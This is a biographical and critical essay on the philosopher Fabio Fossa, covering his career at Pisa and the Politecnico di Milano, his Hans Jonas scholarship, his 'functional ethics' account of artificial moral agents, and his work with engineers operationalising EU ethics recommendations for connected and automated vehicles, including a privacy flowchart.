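# Fabio Fossa: career and work in the ethics of robots, AI and automated driving

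## From moral philosophy in Pisa to a mechanical engineering department in Milan

Fabio Fossa is an Italian moral philosopher who works on the ethics of technology, particularly robots, artificial intelligence and automated driving. By 2025 he was a tenure-track assistant professor in the Department of Mechanical Engineering of the Politecnico di Milano, a technical university. He also specialises in the thought of Hans Jonas (1903–1993), the German-Jewish philosopher of technology and responsibility.

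Fossa's main field is applied ethics, which takes up the moral questions that arise within particular practices and professions. In *Che cosa sono le etiche applicate?* (2018), he recounts how it began in medicine and then spread to business, the environment, engineering and computing. Machine ethics is one of the newer branches, and it differs from most of the others because its practitioners set out to build something. In *Etica funzionale. Considerazioni filosofiche sulla teoria dell'agire morale artificiale* (2020), Fossa writes that they aim to develop technologies that manage the moral as well as the technical side of a task.

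An artificial agent is a machine or program that carries out a task without constant human supervision. An artificial moral agent is one whose designers have made its behaviour take moral values into account. Fossa calls what it does functional ethics, meaning that it carries out its functions independently and in line with values that humans have set. Most of his work since 2021 concerns connected and automated vehicles, which are artificial agents that do some or all of the driving themselves and exchange data with other vehicles or with infrastructure.

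### The doctorate and the problem of application

Fossa earned his doctorate in moral philosophy at the universities of Pisa and Florence in 2017. His thesis, *Che cosa significa applicare?* ("What does it mean to apply?"), dealt with applied ethics, machine ethics and hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, and the examiners awarded it honours. "Application" here means how general norms bear on particular cases. Fossa had presented the theme in English at a conference in Sapporo in October 2016, and the resulting paper, *What is Moral Application?*, appeared in a 2017 volume from Hokkaido University's Center for Applied Ethics and Philosophy. The paper already outlines much of what he later says about machines.

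The paper begins with the question of whether applied ethics is a single field. The philosopher Fritz Allhoff had claimed that business ethics, medical ethics, engineering ethics and the rest are autonomous fields with their own problems and categories. Fossa replies that each tries to close a gap between what happens and what people think should happen. If so, they share the problem of application, and it makes little sense to debate it separately in each field.

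He finds two models of application in the literature. In the deductive model, the ethicist applies a general principle, such as a Kantian or utilitarian one, to the facts of a case and infers what to do. Critics have found this too abstract and rigid, and few theorists still defend it. The procedural model doesn't choose between principles, so participants can draw on any moral outlook. The ethicist guides them through a fixed series of steps to collect, classify and weigh the morally relevant considerations until they reach a decision that most of them can accept. The ethicist's expertise lies in managing this procedure.

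Fossa objects that both models treat moral theory as a tool, and a tool's performance can be judged only against an end that has already been chosen. His example is hanging a picture. Afterwards one can ask whether the hammering could have been more efficient, and whether it was a good idea to hang that picture on that wall. Assessing the tool answers only the first question. But moral thinking is largely about which ends are worth having, so a concept of application that measures only efficiency leaves out the content of ethics. He adds objections that others had raised separately: moral wisdom is more than a set of skills, no rule can replace judgment about the case at hand, and framing a problem well often matters more than solving it.

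As an alternative, he turns to Hans-Georg Gadamer, the German philosopher of hermeneutics. For Gadamer, a reader always comes to a text from a particular situation, with a history and interests, and the text has meaning only in its encounters with such readers. The reader therefore doesn't grasp the meaning first and apply it to the present afterwards. Fossa proposes that values work the same way. A person recognises something as worthy of respect in a concrete situation and tries to affirm it there, so applying the value is already part of understanding it.

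Fossa's criticism of procedures is much stronger than his constructive proposal. Defenders of procedures could reply that a procedure can include a step at which people exercise judgment. Fossa answers in a footnote that procedures, and even machines, may assist moral deliberation so long as judgment keeps control over them. He thinks machine ethics has begun to reverse this order, and that some of its authors now describe human moral experience in robotic terms. His hermeneutic proposal comes with no worked case, so an engineer could accept all of it and still not know what to do differently when designing. Fossa concedes that his conclusion is tentative and that practitioners reasonably want solutions and teachable methods.

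### Posts from 2017 to 2025

The most detailed public record of Fossa's career is Politecnico di Milano's *I Verbale* (2023), the minutes of a hiring committee. From 2017 to 2018 he held a research fellowship at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa for the project "Robots, Corruption, and Social Trust". In 2018/2019 he taught ethics to students on the artificial intelligence track of the University of Pisa's master's degree in computer science. He spent part of autumn 2018 at the University of Konstanz, which keeps Jonas's papers. He held a postdoctoral post in philosophy at the University of Turin from 2019 to 2020, and in 2019 he also sat on the ethics working group of the Italian foundation Leonardo – Civiltà delle Macchine.

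Fossa began teaching at the Politecnico di Milano in 2019/2020 and started a postdoctoral post there in 2020. From 2021 he belonged to a working group on ethical and legal AI within AI4EU, a European research project. On 21 April 2023, a committee met to fill a junior fixed-term post in moral philosophy in the Department of Mechanical Engineering and ranked Fossa first with 265.5 points. It judged his publications excellent and noted that he had won no prizes. The minutes record the ranking but do not show whether he signed a contract.

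Some profiles of Fossa are out of date. The one he wrote for the directory PhilPeople still lists him as a lecturer and postdoc. More recently, he signed an advertisement for a doctoral student, 4TU.Ethics' *Ethical Issues of Academic Research on Defence Technology* (2025), as tenure-track assistant professor in the ethics of technology.

### Why a mechanical engineering department employs a philosopher

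The Politecnico's mechanical engineering department chose to have its own moral philosopher, though universities usually house them in philosophy departments and lend them to engineers for a course or two. The 2023 post belonged to the Sustainable Mobility Center, a national research centre, which suggests that the department saw ethics as part of its transport research. Politecnico di Milano (2024) made this more explicit on 30 May 2024, when it advertised a full-time, six-year tenure-track post in moral philosophy, again in mechanical engineering, under the heading "engineering ethics: sustainable mobility, dual-use technologies and food technologies". (Dual-use technologies have both civilian and military uses.) The researcher is to use moral philosophy to study the ethical questions and social effects of emerging technologies, do a significant part of the work in teams of engineers, and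 teach the ethics of technology and transport in English. Teaching and student services take up 350 hours a year.

The call is good evidence of what the department wanted. In 2025 Fossa held the same type of position in the same department, and his work fits the programme closely, but the call does not name the winner, so it cannot confirm that this was the post he obtained.

European policy probably gave the department a further reason. In September 2020 the European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, in which an expert group made recommendations on safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. Engineers have to carry out such recommendations, and Fossa took them up with the engineer Federico Cheli's group. The Politecnico also had a direct link to the experts through Filippo Santoni de Sio. His staff page at Delft University of Technology,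 *Dr. Filippo Santoni de Sio*, lists him as rapporteur to the Commission's group on driverless mobility and as an adjunct professor in the ethics of transportation in Milan.

Working this way puts a philosopher at a disadvantage in hiring, and the hiring papers give a rough idea of how much. In 2023 the committee gave each of Fossa's single-authored works three points for individual contribution, but gave only one to an article on putting the European recommendations into practice, which came out of joint work between philosophers and engineers. Co-authorship matters less under the 2024 rules, since individual contribution counts for at most one point in nine. However, those rules also multiply each publication's score by a factor between zero and one for its fit with moral philosophy or related interdisciplinary topics, so a paper that the assessors judged to be plain engineering would score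 zero regardless of its quality.

### Hans Jonas

Fossa's research on Jonas is connected to his work on the ethics of machines, although the committee of 2023 described them as two separate lines. *What is Moral Application?* draws on Jonas's *The Phenomenon of Life* for its argument about tools and ends, and Fossa returns to Jonas's question of what technology does to human self-understanding in his writing on robots.

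Fossa has written on Jonas's ideas about images, tradition and human nature, but his first book on Jonas dealt with Gnosticism, a family of religious movements in late antiquity. Gnostics held that a lesser or hostile power had made the material world, and that the true God and the true home of the human spirit lay beyond it. Jonas made his name as a historian of these movements before he turned to biology and ethics. On the usual reading, he came to regard Gnosticism as an enemy because, like the existentialism of his former teacher Martin Heidegger, it split human beings from an alien world, and he tried to overcome that split in his later philosophy of life.

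Fossa questioned this reading in a 2014 book, *Il concetto di Dio dopo Auschwitz*, and again in a 2020 article, *Nihilism, Existentialism, – and Gnosticism?* He argued that the usual reading confuses dualism with nihilism. Gnosticism is dualist but not nihilist, because the Gnostic is a stranger in the world who still belongs and answers to something beyond it. In Heidegger's existentialism, as Jonas saw it, people are just as estranged but have nothing beyond the world to turn to. Gnosticism could therefore have helped Jonas to see what was missing in Heidegger and to correct it.

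Fossa suggests that Gnosticism might have been one source of inspiration among others. He is right to be cautious, because the article rests mainly on a close reading of one essay, which Jonas revised and republished several times in English and German. Such a reading can show that the Gnostic material was available to Jonas and suited to the purpose, but it is harder to prove that it influenced him. Cahana (2018) takes a similar view in *A Gnostic Critic of Modernity*, arguing that Jonas never tried to overcome Gnosticism and kept using it to criticize the modern world. The two positions are compatible, though Fossa presents Gnosticism as a help in rebuilding philosophy after Heidegger.

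Fossa, Paolo Becchi and Roberto Franzini Tibaldeo have also written the history of Jonas's reception in Italy, in a 2019 article and a 2021 entry in a German handbook. According to the entry's abstract on PhilPeople, Italy was unusual in that scholars had known Jonas as an authority on Gnosticism long before the wider public discovered him through *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (*The Imperative of Responsibility*), which came out in Italian in 1990. This may partly explain why an Italian student of Jonas would begin with the Gnostics.

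In 2017 Fossa edited and translated *Sulle cause e gli usi della filosofia e altri scritti inediti*, a volume of unpublished papers that Jonas wrote mostly during his years in Canada. A review in La Civiltà Cattolica praised Fossa's introductory essay and singled out the thesis that philosophy has both its cause and its purpose in life itself. Jonas had ended the title lecture, from 1955, with a few brief notes on what philosophy is good for. In *A cosa serve la filosofia?* (2018), Fossa tries to reconstruct Jonas's answer from his remarks on Socrates and Francis Bacon, and arrives at philosophy as a "science of the image of man". He calls this reading hypothetical.

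### Colleagues, a journal, a textbook and a doctoral project

At the Politecnico, Fossa belongs to META, a network of scholars in the humanities and social sciences who work on science and technology. It had 28 members in 2025, from departments including design, mathematics, energy, management and electronics. META's *People* page lists Fossa as the only faculty member from mechanical engineering. He joined META's steering committee in 2020, but the page now lists a board of three that does not include him. It also names him as editor-in-chief of *InCircolo*, an Italian journal of philosophy and culture, and as a founding member of Zetesis, a philosophical association that began in Pisa in 2014. He has published in *InCircolo* on Jonas and on the analogy between robots and organisms.

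*Automi e persone* (2021), a textbook by Fossa, Schiaffonati and Tamburrini, introduces Italian readers to the ethics of artificial intelligence and robotics. Viola Schiaffonati, a philosopher of science, coordinates META. The opening part, on decisions and responsibility, covers machine learning, digital medicine and autonomous vehicles. The chapters on institutions cover algorithmic surveillance and censorship, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and the environmental cost of computing. The book then turns to direct interaction between people and machines, beginning with social robots. It does not discuss humanoid robots, which dominate popular discussion, until chapter nine.

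Fossa's most recent project moves away from vehicles. It is a doctoral project, advertised in 2025, on whether universities should do research on military technology, and it develops the "dual-use" part of the 2024 programme. According to the 4TU.Ethics notice, the student will systematically assess the arguments for and against, drawing on engineering, research and military ethics, and will review historical and current cases. The project also has an empirical part, with interactive sessions in which doctoral students, researchers and professors of the Politecnico explore and discuss their moral intuitions. It started in November 2025 with three years of funding, and META's page lists Bianca Curioni as the doctoral student working on the subject. The sessions will need careful handling because the participants belong to the institution whose research is under discussion, and those with the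 most at stake may be reluctant to talk.

### Main publications

PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophical writing, lists around forty works by Fossa, about a dozen of them on Jonas. The works below are the most important for his career and arguments.

- 2014: *Il concetto di Dio dopo Auschwitz. Hans Jonas e la Gnosi*, his first book.
- 2017: *What is Moral Application?*; also the edition of Jonas's unpublished papers.
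- 2018: *Artificial Moral Agents: Moral Mentors or Sensible Tools?*
- 2019: *"I don't trust you, you faker!" On Trust, Reliance, and Artificial Agency*.
- 2020: *Etica funzionale*; *Nihilism, Existentialism, – and Gnosticism?*
- 2021: *Automi e persone*, with Schiaffonati and Guglielmo Tamburrini; *Artificial Agency and the Game of Semantic Extension*.
- 2022: *Operationalizing the Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*; *Gender Bias and Conversational Agents*, with Irene Sucameli.
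- 2023: *Ethics of Driving Automation*, a monograph; *Connected and Automated Vehicles: Integrating Engineering and Ethics*, a collection edited with Cheli.
- 2024: *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy: the case of driving automation*.
- 2025: *Interface Design for Responsible Remote Driving*.

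## Artificial moral agents and human-like machines

### Continuity and discontinuity

Philosophers disagree about what an artificial moral agent is, and in *Artificial moral agents*, Fossa (2018) calls the two sides the continuity and discontinuity approaches. On the continuity approach, there is no significant qualitative difference between artificial and human moral agents, so they are the same kind of thing. On the discontinuity approach, they differ in kind, however similar their behaviour looks. Fossa considers Nick Bostrom and Eric Dietrich to have taken the continuity approach furthest. For the discontinuity approach, he draws on Deborah Johnson and Joanna Bryson and connects their claims with what Heidegger and Jonas wrote about people and their technological products.

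The paper's subtitle, "moral mentors or sensible tools?", refers to the consequences of each view. If humans and machines differ only in degree, a machine could come to surpass us, and might then teach us or replace us. If they differ in kind, a machine that respects values is still an instrument, and people are responsible for what it does. The two options can overlap, however. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019) replied to critics of machine ethics in separately signed sections, some of them by Fossa. Two of his co-authors, Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, hold that machines lack the qualities that make humans morally responsible, but that well-designed machines could be good role models for us.

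In 2018 Fossa called continuity a necessary postulate of machine ethics, so he does not simply reject it. Fossa (2020), in *Robot morali?*, explains why it is necessary. Anyone who wants to build a machine that respects values needs a model to copy, and humans are the only beings known to act fully in line with values. But engineers cannot work from a description that fits only humans, so they have to restate moral agency in abstract terms. Fossa uses Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders's version, in which an agent reacts to its surroundings (interactivity), can start processes without an outside stimulus (autonomy) and can change its own rules through experience (adaptability). An agent that can also cause morally significant effects is a moral agent. On this account, humans no longer define moral agency but are its most advanced case so far.

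Fossa accepts all this within engineering. He objects when people treat the model as a discovery about human morality, since the engineers removed whatever is peculiar to humans before they started. His objection seems right, but "necessary postulate" is too strong. To copy a function, an engineer needs only some likeness between original and copy, and can stay neutral on whether they are the same kind of thing. The roboticist Alan Winfield builds minimally ethical robots even though he writes, in the joint reply of Poulsen and colleagues, that a "huge gulf" separates such machines from full moral agents.

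### Functional ethics

In *Etica funzionale*, Fossa (2020) develops the discontinuity approach into a theory of what artificial moral agents do. He starts from the delegation of tasks to machines. A person choosing videos for children would use moral judgment to leave out the offensive ones. If an algorithm chooses them instead, the moral part of the task passes to it too, whether or not anybody planned for this. Machine ethicists therefore want to give the system a functional analogue of judgment, so that it produces roughly what an ordinary user would have produced from the same input.

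Fossa examines two classifications to find out where such systems differ from people. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen place agents on a chart with two axes, autonomy and sensitivity to moral values. Operational morality is lowest on both axes and covers passive devices with a moral purpose, such as safety catches on guns and speed bumps. Full moral agency is highest on both, and only humans have it at present. Functional morality covers the area between, with varying amounts of each quality. Wallach and Allen think that technology tends towards more autonomy anyway, while sensitivity to values is harder to achieve and is therefore the task of machine ethics. Fossa objects that "autonomy" and "sensitivity" have the same meaning at every point on the chart, so a machine could reach full moral agency just by acquiring more of both, which is the continuity approach again.

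James Moor's classification pays more attention to what each kind of agent can do:

- Ethical impact agents are technologies whose mere introduction has moral consequences, for instance by improving the lives of disabled people.
- Implicit ethical agents have values fixed in their design. Fossa's example is a program that advertises jobs and ignores users' sex where considering it would be discriminatory.
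- Explicit ethical agents compare possible courses of action by parameters that stand for values, act on the result and supply information about how they reached it.
- Full ethical agents have consciousness, intentionality and free will, and can reason about ethics and justify their decisions.

Fossa doubts that notions as contested as consciousness and free will can settle the decisive difference between explicit and full agents, so he looks for it in what moral life consists of. People try to live by their values and also ask which values deserve it, and in human experience these two activities are inseparable. We introduce machines into society to carry out given tasks, and we expect them to respect our values, not to determine what those values should be. Fossa therefore says that humans have a direct relation to values and machines a mediated one, and that no increase in computing power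 can turn the mediated relation into a direct one. He keeps Wallach and Allen's name for the middle of the chart, but in his functional ethics this category is no longer a stage on the way to full moral agency.

Heteronomy, Kant's term for the opposite of moral autonomy, means taking one's values from outside oneself. Fossa argues that humans are never completely heteronomous, even when they follow orders. As Gadamer observed, someone who receives a command has to work out what it requires in the situation at hand, and this leaves room to refuse. Jonas added that even a subordinate who does not share a superior's purpose adopts, for his own reasons, the purpose of carrying it out. The superior can only pretend that the subordinate is a robot. "I was only following orders" therefore fails as a moral excuse, and calling people heteronomous means accusing them of denying a responsibility they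 still have.

Jonas distinguished between having a purpose and carrying one out, and a machine only carries one out. It gives up no responsibility when it conforms to values that others have set, so the word "heteronomy" describes it without blame. Fossa calls this full heteronomy and thinks artificial agents are its first real instance. He uses the concept against critics who fear that moral machines would have the mind of a bureaucrat or a psychopath. He replies that those are failings only in a being with a direct relation to values, and that blind conformity is what we want from a machine. But we want it only where the values are well specified, and Fossa himself refers in a footnote to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, on the dangers of machines that take instructions literally. His reply to the critics does not address the harm such machines could do.

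### Learned values and the loan example

One objection to Fossa is that many systems now learn from data, so nobody writes their values in. He answers with the example of a system trained to advise on loans that turns out to discriminate by skin colour. It would be unreasonable to treat this result as evidence against the value of non-discrimination. People would instead correct the system according to a value that they have set for themselves. They would check the data or, if the program had evolved by selection, revise the measure that selects the better variants.

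The example shows convincingly that humans keep authority over values, but it shows less about the machine. A human loan officer might learn the job from colleagues' past decisions and pick up the same prejudice. The bank would correct the officer too, rather than change its view of discrimination. Yet on Fossa's account the officer has a direct relation to values, so being corrected cannot be what distinguishes the machine from the officer.

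Fossa's case depends more on a separate argument, that a learning system extracts a statistical tendency from its data without considering what ought to be the case. The result is a parameter that has moral meaning only from a human point of view. Writing a value into the code and letting the system learn it differ only in method, because in both cases the system receives the value as given.

This is persuasive for the loan system. It is harder to apply to a system that has learned from people's arguments about values as well as from their decisions, and that gives reasons when someone questions its output. Fossa could reply that these reasons are statistical products too, but then no behaviour could count against his thesis, and he would need to explain what setting a value involves beyond behaviour. He has set aside consciousness and free will, and the closest he comes to replacing them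 is his remark that people who live by values also question them. The loan example supports a claim about who should have the last word, but the claim that machines cannot have a direct relation to values needs more support than he gives it.

Even if machines only carry out values, people have to supply them, and Fossa lists three practical problems. People have to choose the values without imposing one culture's outlook, treating users paternalistically or leaving the matter to technicians. They then have to translate the values into code, and a value changes when it becomes a parameter. The loan case makes both steps look easier than they are, because almost everyone opposes discrimination. Engineers would still have to decide whether avoiding discrimination means equal approval rates for different groups or equal treatment of applicants with similar finances, and the two can conflict.

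His remaining worry is moral deskilling, the loss of moral skill through lack of practice. Doctors, judges and everyone else who makes moral decisions need judgment, which they acquire by using it. If they leave decisions to recommendation systems, they may get better results but lose the ability to produce them on their own. Erica Neely, another contributor to the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, thinks this unlikely, since people who own calculators still do some arithmetic themselves. The comparison holds for individuals who can choose when to use the machine, but employees may have no choice if their hospital or court has adopted a recommendation system.

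### Superintelligence

Artificial moral agents often come up in discussions of superintelligence, the hypothesis that AI will surpass human intelligence in everything it does. Fossa found an official example in the draft ethics guidelines that the European Commission's expert group on AI published in December 2018. The experts listed artificial moral agents among possible long-term risks, together with artificial consciousness and general AI, and defined a moral agent as a system that forms normative judgments autonomously and acts on them. They could not agree on how real the issue was. In Fossa's view, artificial moral agents are grouped with these topics only because people picture them as doubles of human moral agents or as replacements for them, as the continuity approach does. Without that approach, they are a design problem for the present.

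That explains the association well, but it does not resolve questions about superintelligence itself, because Fossa defines superintelligence by performance. A machine could outperform people at every task and still receive all its ends from outside. One can therefore accept his distinction between direct and mediated relations to values and still expect or fear superintelligence.

Fossa also mentions in passing that the continuity view is implausible and futuristic. If he meant that machines of that ability were far-fetched, the remark now looks wrong. By late 2026, AI systems have proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. His conceptual argument is unaffected, because he sets plausibility aside before making it. He also takes the future seriously as a subject. In *Etica dell'Intelligenza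 Artificiale*, also from 2020, he writes that the challenges awaiting moral thought include critical reflection on digital technology and human life.

### Whether anyone needs artificial moral agents

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins reject six reasons that machine ethicists give for building such agents, including that they are inevitable, would prevent harm and are needed for the public to trust machines. They argue that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. For example, Corti, a system that advises emergency operators on whether a caller may be having a heart attack, leaves the decision to the operator. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also argue that engineers who want machines that do not hurt people should call them safe robots rather than moral agents.

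In his sections of the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, Fossa argues that if a task requires moral agency when a person does it, handing the whole task to an unsupervised machine also hands over a moral role. He says Corti is not a counterexample because it only supports people, but it would need moral sensitivity if it ran the entire emergency service. Designers could make a machine freeze whenever a moral question arose, but it would then no longer work autonomously and would lose its appeal. He sees three options for automated cars: banning them, building them without moral sensitivity, or building them with it. He prefers the last option.

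A year later, Fossa himself mentions another option, "meaningful human control", in which the system manages the technical side of a task and a person keeps the moral side. Researchers have explored this for weapons, surgical robots and cars, and he grants that such alternatives may cast doubt on the need for machine ethics. He has some reason to doubt that it would work in cars, where events can happen too fast for people to react. His argument therefore supports only the conclusion that if people fully automate tasks of this kind, they will need machines that take values into account.

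He also denies that "safe" can replace "moral". In his example, a robot a hundred years from now feeds a very weak patient whose judgment is intact. She decides to stop eating, and the robot keeps feeding her without hurting her physically. The robot is safe, yet many people would find its behaviour immoral. The example succeeds, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept a rule that the robot must stop when a competent patient refuses, and still object to calling it a moral agent. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the name, and Fossa dislikes the word "agent" too. He agrees with many of their criticisms but thinks they apply only to people who regard artificial moral agents as essentially equal to humans.

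Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan defend artificial moral agents more directly. *Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2025 survey by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, reports Formosa and Ryan's reply that moral disagreement makes such machines harder to build but not impossible, since people also disagree about human decisions. Fossa shares their conclusion that the machines are worth developing, but he would add that it is up to humans to settle the disagreement. Of the ten recent papers in the survey, only Formosa and Ryan's openly favours developing artificial moral agents, while two oppose it and seven take no side. The survey includes nothing by Fossa, although two of the positions it describes are close to his. Amanda Sharkey calls robots "moral entities" for which humans remain responsible, and Sven Nyholm thinks they make sense only as tools.

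### Trust, borrowed words and gender cues

In Fossa's view, the continuity approach treats a similarity as an identity, and he sees the same risk in more ordinary talk about machines. In *«I Don't trust you, you faker!» On Trust, reliance, and artificial agency*, Fossa (2019) asks whether people can trust an artificial agent. People mostly delegate tasks to such agents, and he argues that "reliance" describes this more accurately than "trust". But users also depend on the people who designed, made, sold and deployed the machine, so the machine mediates trust between those people and the user.

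His answer depends on how trust differs from reliance, which is disputed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Annette Baier held that to trust people is to rely on their goodwill. On that account, a machine without goodwill cannot be trustworthy. Katherine Hawley denies that goodwill or motives make the difference and ties trust to commitments. Fossa could accept this too, since the machine's makers are the ones who commit themselves. *Hybrid Trust* (2023), which cites his paper, argues instead that if engineers implement moral values in a technology, then in a sense it has moral obligations towards people, so trust in it can be partly moral. Functional ethics suggests the reply that the obligations belong to the company that chose the values.

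Fossa's 2021 paper *Artificial Agency and the Game of Semantic Extension* examines how people extend words for living things, such as "autonomous", "intelligent" and "creative", to machines. Writers who feel uneasy about this put the words in inverted commas, which marks the problem without solving it. The word "autonomous", for example, means in robotics that a machine works without constant supervision, while in ethics it means that people set their own ends. A reader who moves from one sense to the other without noticing accepts continuity between humans and machines without an argument for it.

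He does not recommend returning to the language of tools, because calling a self-driving car a tool like a hammer or a dishwasher leaves out the fact that its designers have copied the way living things function. He also rejects the idea that a way of speaking is justified just because people use it. Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of thinking machines without expecting to be contradicted, and some philosophers conclude that there is little point in resisting such changes. Fossa replies that people already argue about these words and give reasons, which presupposes that some choices are better than others. He is right that criticism is possible, though this alone does not show that any particular word is wrong.

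Other authors dispute the contrast between human agents and instruments that Fossa's criticism relies on. In *Can artificial agents act?*, Striano challenges this division and looks for a "de-humanised theory of action". In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle share Fossa's suspicion of claims that AI models are gaining agency, but they object to treating agency purely as a property of an individual. If they are right, Fossa is mistaken to ask, in *Etica funzionale*, what a machine has or lacks by itself. His account of trust fits their view better because it includes designers, sellers and users.

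Human likeness can also be a design choice. Developers often give conversational agents cues that trigger users' social biases to improve the interaction. A female voice for an obliging assistant would be an example. Fossa and Irene Sucameli asked in 2022 whether, and to what extent, it is ethically sound to deliberately trigger gender biases in this way, according to the abstract on PhilPeople. The question recalls Fossa's early objection to judging a tool by efficiency alone, since a cue can improve performance while confirming a prejudice.

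In *Social Robotics as Moral Education?*, also from 2022, Fossa considers the opposite possibility, that designers might use social robots to fight discrimination. This would suit functional ethics, because the robots would carry out a value that humans had chosen. It would also make it matter more who chooses, since a company that tries to improve its customers' morals has to decide which of their attitudes need improving.

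## Turning ethical principles into engineering questions

According to functional ethics, people choose the values a machine should respect and then have to translate them into its design. For automated vehicles, a group of experts advising the European Commission has chosen many of these values, and Fossa has worked with engineers on translating them.

### The European report

In 2017 a task force of EU member states called for a European discussion of the ethics of connected and automated vehicles, and in 2019 the European Commission set up a group of fourteen independent experts. Santoni de Sio (2021), in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles*, lists the members as four philosophers, four transport engineers, two lawyers, two psychologists, a data scientist and a social scientist. The group held six formal meetings, including a workshop with policymakers,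 researchers and industry, and delivered its report in June 2020. The experts thought the report was necessary because legislation alone might not keep the vehicles' development and use in line with ethical principles.

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) start from eight principles: non-maleficence (doing no harm), beneficence, dignity, personal autonomy, responsibility, justice, solidarity and inclusive deliberation. The first six are common in AI ethics. The last two reflect the group's concern for vulnerable people and for giving everyone affected a say.

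The experts derive twenty recommendations from these principles, six on road safety, nine on data and algorithms, and five on responsibility. Some are fairly definite, such as the recommendation that vehicles may have to behave differently around cyclists and pedestrians to give them the same protection as other road users. Others are less specific. The experts want the algorithms behind "relevant" applications to be explainable, but give little guidance on which applications are relevant. They also ask for strong protection of personal data, but say little about operations that the vehicle cannot perform without such data. They acknowledge that manufacturers, policymakers and researchers will sometimes have to find the specific tools themselves.

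### Principles for AI in Italy

Fossa already knew the problem from having helped to write a list of principles himself. In *Una prospettiva etica sull'Intelligenza Artificiale* ("An ethical perspective on artificial intelligence"), he and four co-authors derived rights and practical recommendations for AI from the founding documents of Italian and international society (Quintarelli, Corea and colleagues, 2019). They worked by consent, including a statement if nobody had a significant objection, so individual members did not necessarily agree with every sentence.

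An expanded English version, *A principle-based approach to AI* (Corea, Fossa and colleagues, 2022), followed three years later. It arranges nine values on individual, social and global levels. Human dignity comes first, and sustainability is among the global values. The paper uses the Italian Constitution to show how a member state can make European norms more specific. Article 111, for instance, obliges judges to give reasons for their decisions, so it is especially important that a court can explain the output of any system it uses.

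The most practical proposal from Corea and colleagues is "redress by design". Even a statistical system that works properly will be wrong about some people, perhaps two in a hundred, and might deny them a service they have a right to. A working speed camera, by comparison, establishes whether a driver was speeding. An appeal may cost too much, take too long or fail to repair the damage to someone's reputation. Designers should therefore provide ways to find and correct wrong decisions from the start, such as alternative procedures or an ombudsman. This is close to a design requirement, but an engineer would still have to work out what it means for a particular system. Corea and colleagues leave open how far their recommendations can be put into practice.

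### One function at a time

Fossa, Arrigoni and colleagues (2022) take up that task for the European report in *Operationalizing the Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. The seven authors include Federico Cheli and other engineers at the Politecnico. They developed their method in meetings where philosophers and engineers went through the report in detail.

They call it a function-based working approach. A team picks one function of the vehicle, which may be an automated task or a single operation on data, and describes it technically. It then uses a set of questions or a flowchart to establish which of the European recommendations apply to that function and what they require. The discussion should produce design options and also clarify the ethical concepts, since a team that has to decide what privacy requires of a camera will discover where the general definition is vague. The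 second result recalls Fossa's 2017 claim that applying a value is part of understanding it. The joint paper also begins to supply the worked cases that his early paper lacked.

The authors chose personal autonomy, explainability and privacy as their topics. They consider these less discussed than safety, but not more serious. For autonomy, they ask which driving functions should stay under the user's control, and use route planning as their example.

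The approach is narrower than value sensitive design, a method associated with the computer scientist Batya Friedman. Designers who use that method determine which values matter and how to rank them, study the people affected, and then work on the technology. Fossa and colleagues take the values from the European report and address only how to apply them. They suggest that their approach could be used in that method's technical stage.

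This makes the work manageable, but the team also inherits the report's omissions. The European experts left environmental sustainability, employment and access to transport for later work. Engineers who checked a route planner only against the experts' recommendations could easily miss its effect on a neighbourhood's air, though the team does mention energy use when discussing route planning.

### The privacy flowchart

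The most developed tool concerns privacy, which the authors understand as a person's right to control who obtains and uses information about their personal life. In their view, the European experts too readily assume that data must leave the vehicle. They therefore distinguish between on-board processing, which takes place entirely inside the vehicle, and off-board processing, which also involves other vehicles, roadside equipment or remote computers. Their framework has four parts:

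- **Ethical principle:** privacy is a value that matters in connected and automated driving.
- **Technological principle:** on-board processing is safer for privacy than off-board processing.
- **Aim:** responsible engineers should reduce risks to privacy as far as they can.
- **Maxim:** if an operation uses sensitive information and can run entirely on board, it should.

They take the ethical principle from the European report. They support the technological one by arguing that off-board processing involves more devices and algorithms to secure. They add that functions such as obstacle detection do not technically need outside help. However, on-board processing requires more powerful hardware in each vehicle.

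The flowchart turns the maxim into a sequence of decisions:

1. Identify the operations on data that pose a risk to privacy.
2. Take those that already run entirely on board. If the engineers can handle the risk appropriately, they have mitigated it. If they cannot, they should leave the sensitive data out.
3. Take those that also involve off-board equipment, and ask which of them could run entirely on board.
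   - If an operation could, move it on board and ask whether it still poses a risk. If it does, return to step 2.
   - If it could not, ask whether the engineers can handle the risk appropriately. If they cannot, they should leave the sensitive data out and assess what this does to the system and to other values.

The authors suggest trying this on a system in which vehicles and roadside equipment pool what their sensors detect. Suppose a vehicle's camera records a pedestrian next to some parked cars. The image contains a face and number plates, so it poses a risk. If the designers had planned to send it to a roadside computer that combines images from several vehicles, they are at step 3. A vehicle can recognise a pedestrian without help, so they can move recognition on board. The image is still sensitive there, which takes them back to step 2, and they can have the software remove the face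 and the number plates. One vehicle cannot combine the observations of several, so that operation has to stay off board, but it no longer needs the image because the vehicle can report that there is a pedestrian at a certain position.

The solution depends on dividing one operation into recognising pedestrians and combining observations. Fossa and colleagues discuss such mixed arrangements, but the flowchart has no step for them, so a team without good engineers could follow it correctly and miss the best design. The flowchart also relies on someone to decide when a risk has been handled "appropriately".

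Another difficulty is knowing which data are sensitive. The authors generally treat position, speed and trajectory as low-risk data that may leave the vehicle, but they qualify this in a footnote. Anyone who continuously collects a vehicle's positions could match the start and end of its daily journey with home and work addresses, infer who is travelling, and track that person or predict their movements. In the pedestrian example, the pedestrian stays anonymous, but the vehicle's report also reveals roughly where the vehicle is, and a series of such reports would trace its route and could identify the passenger.

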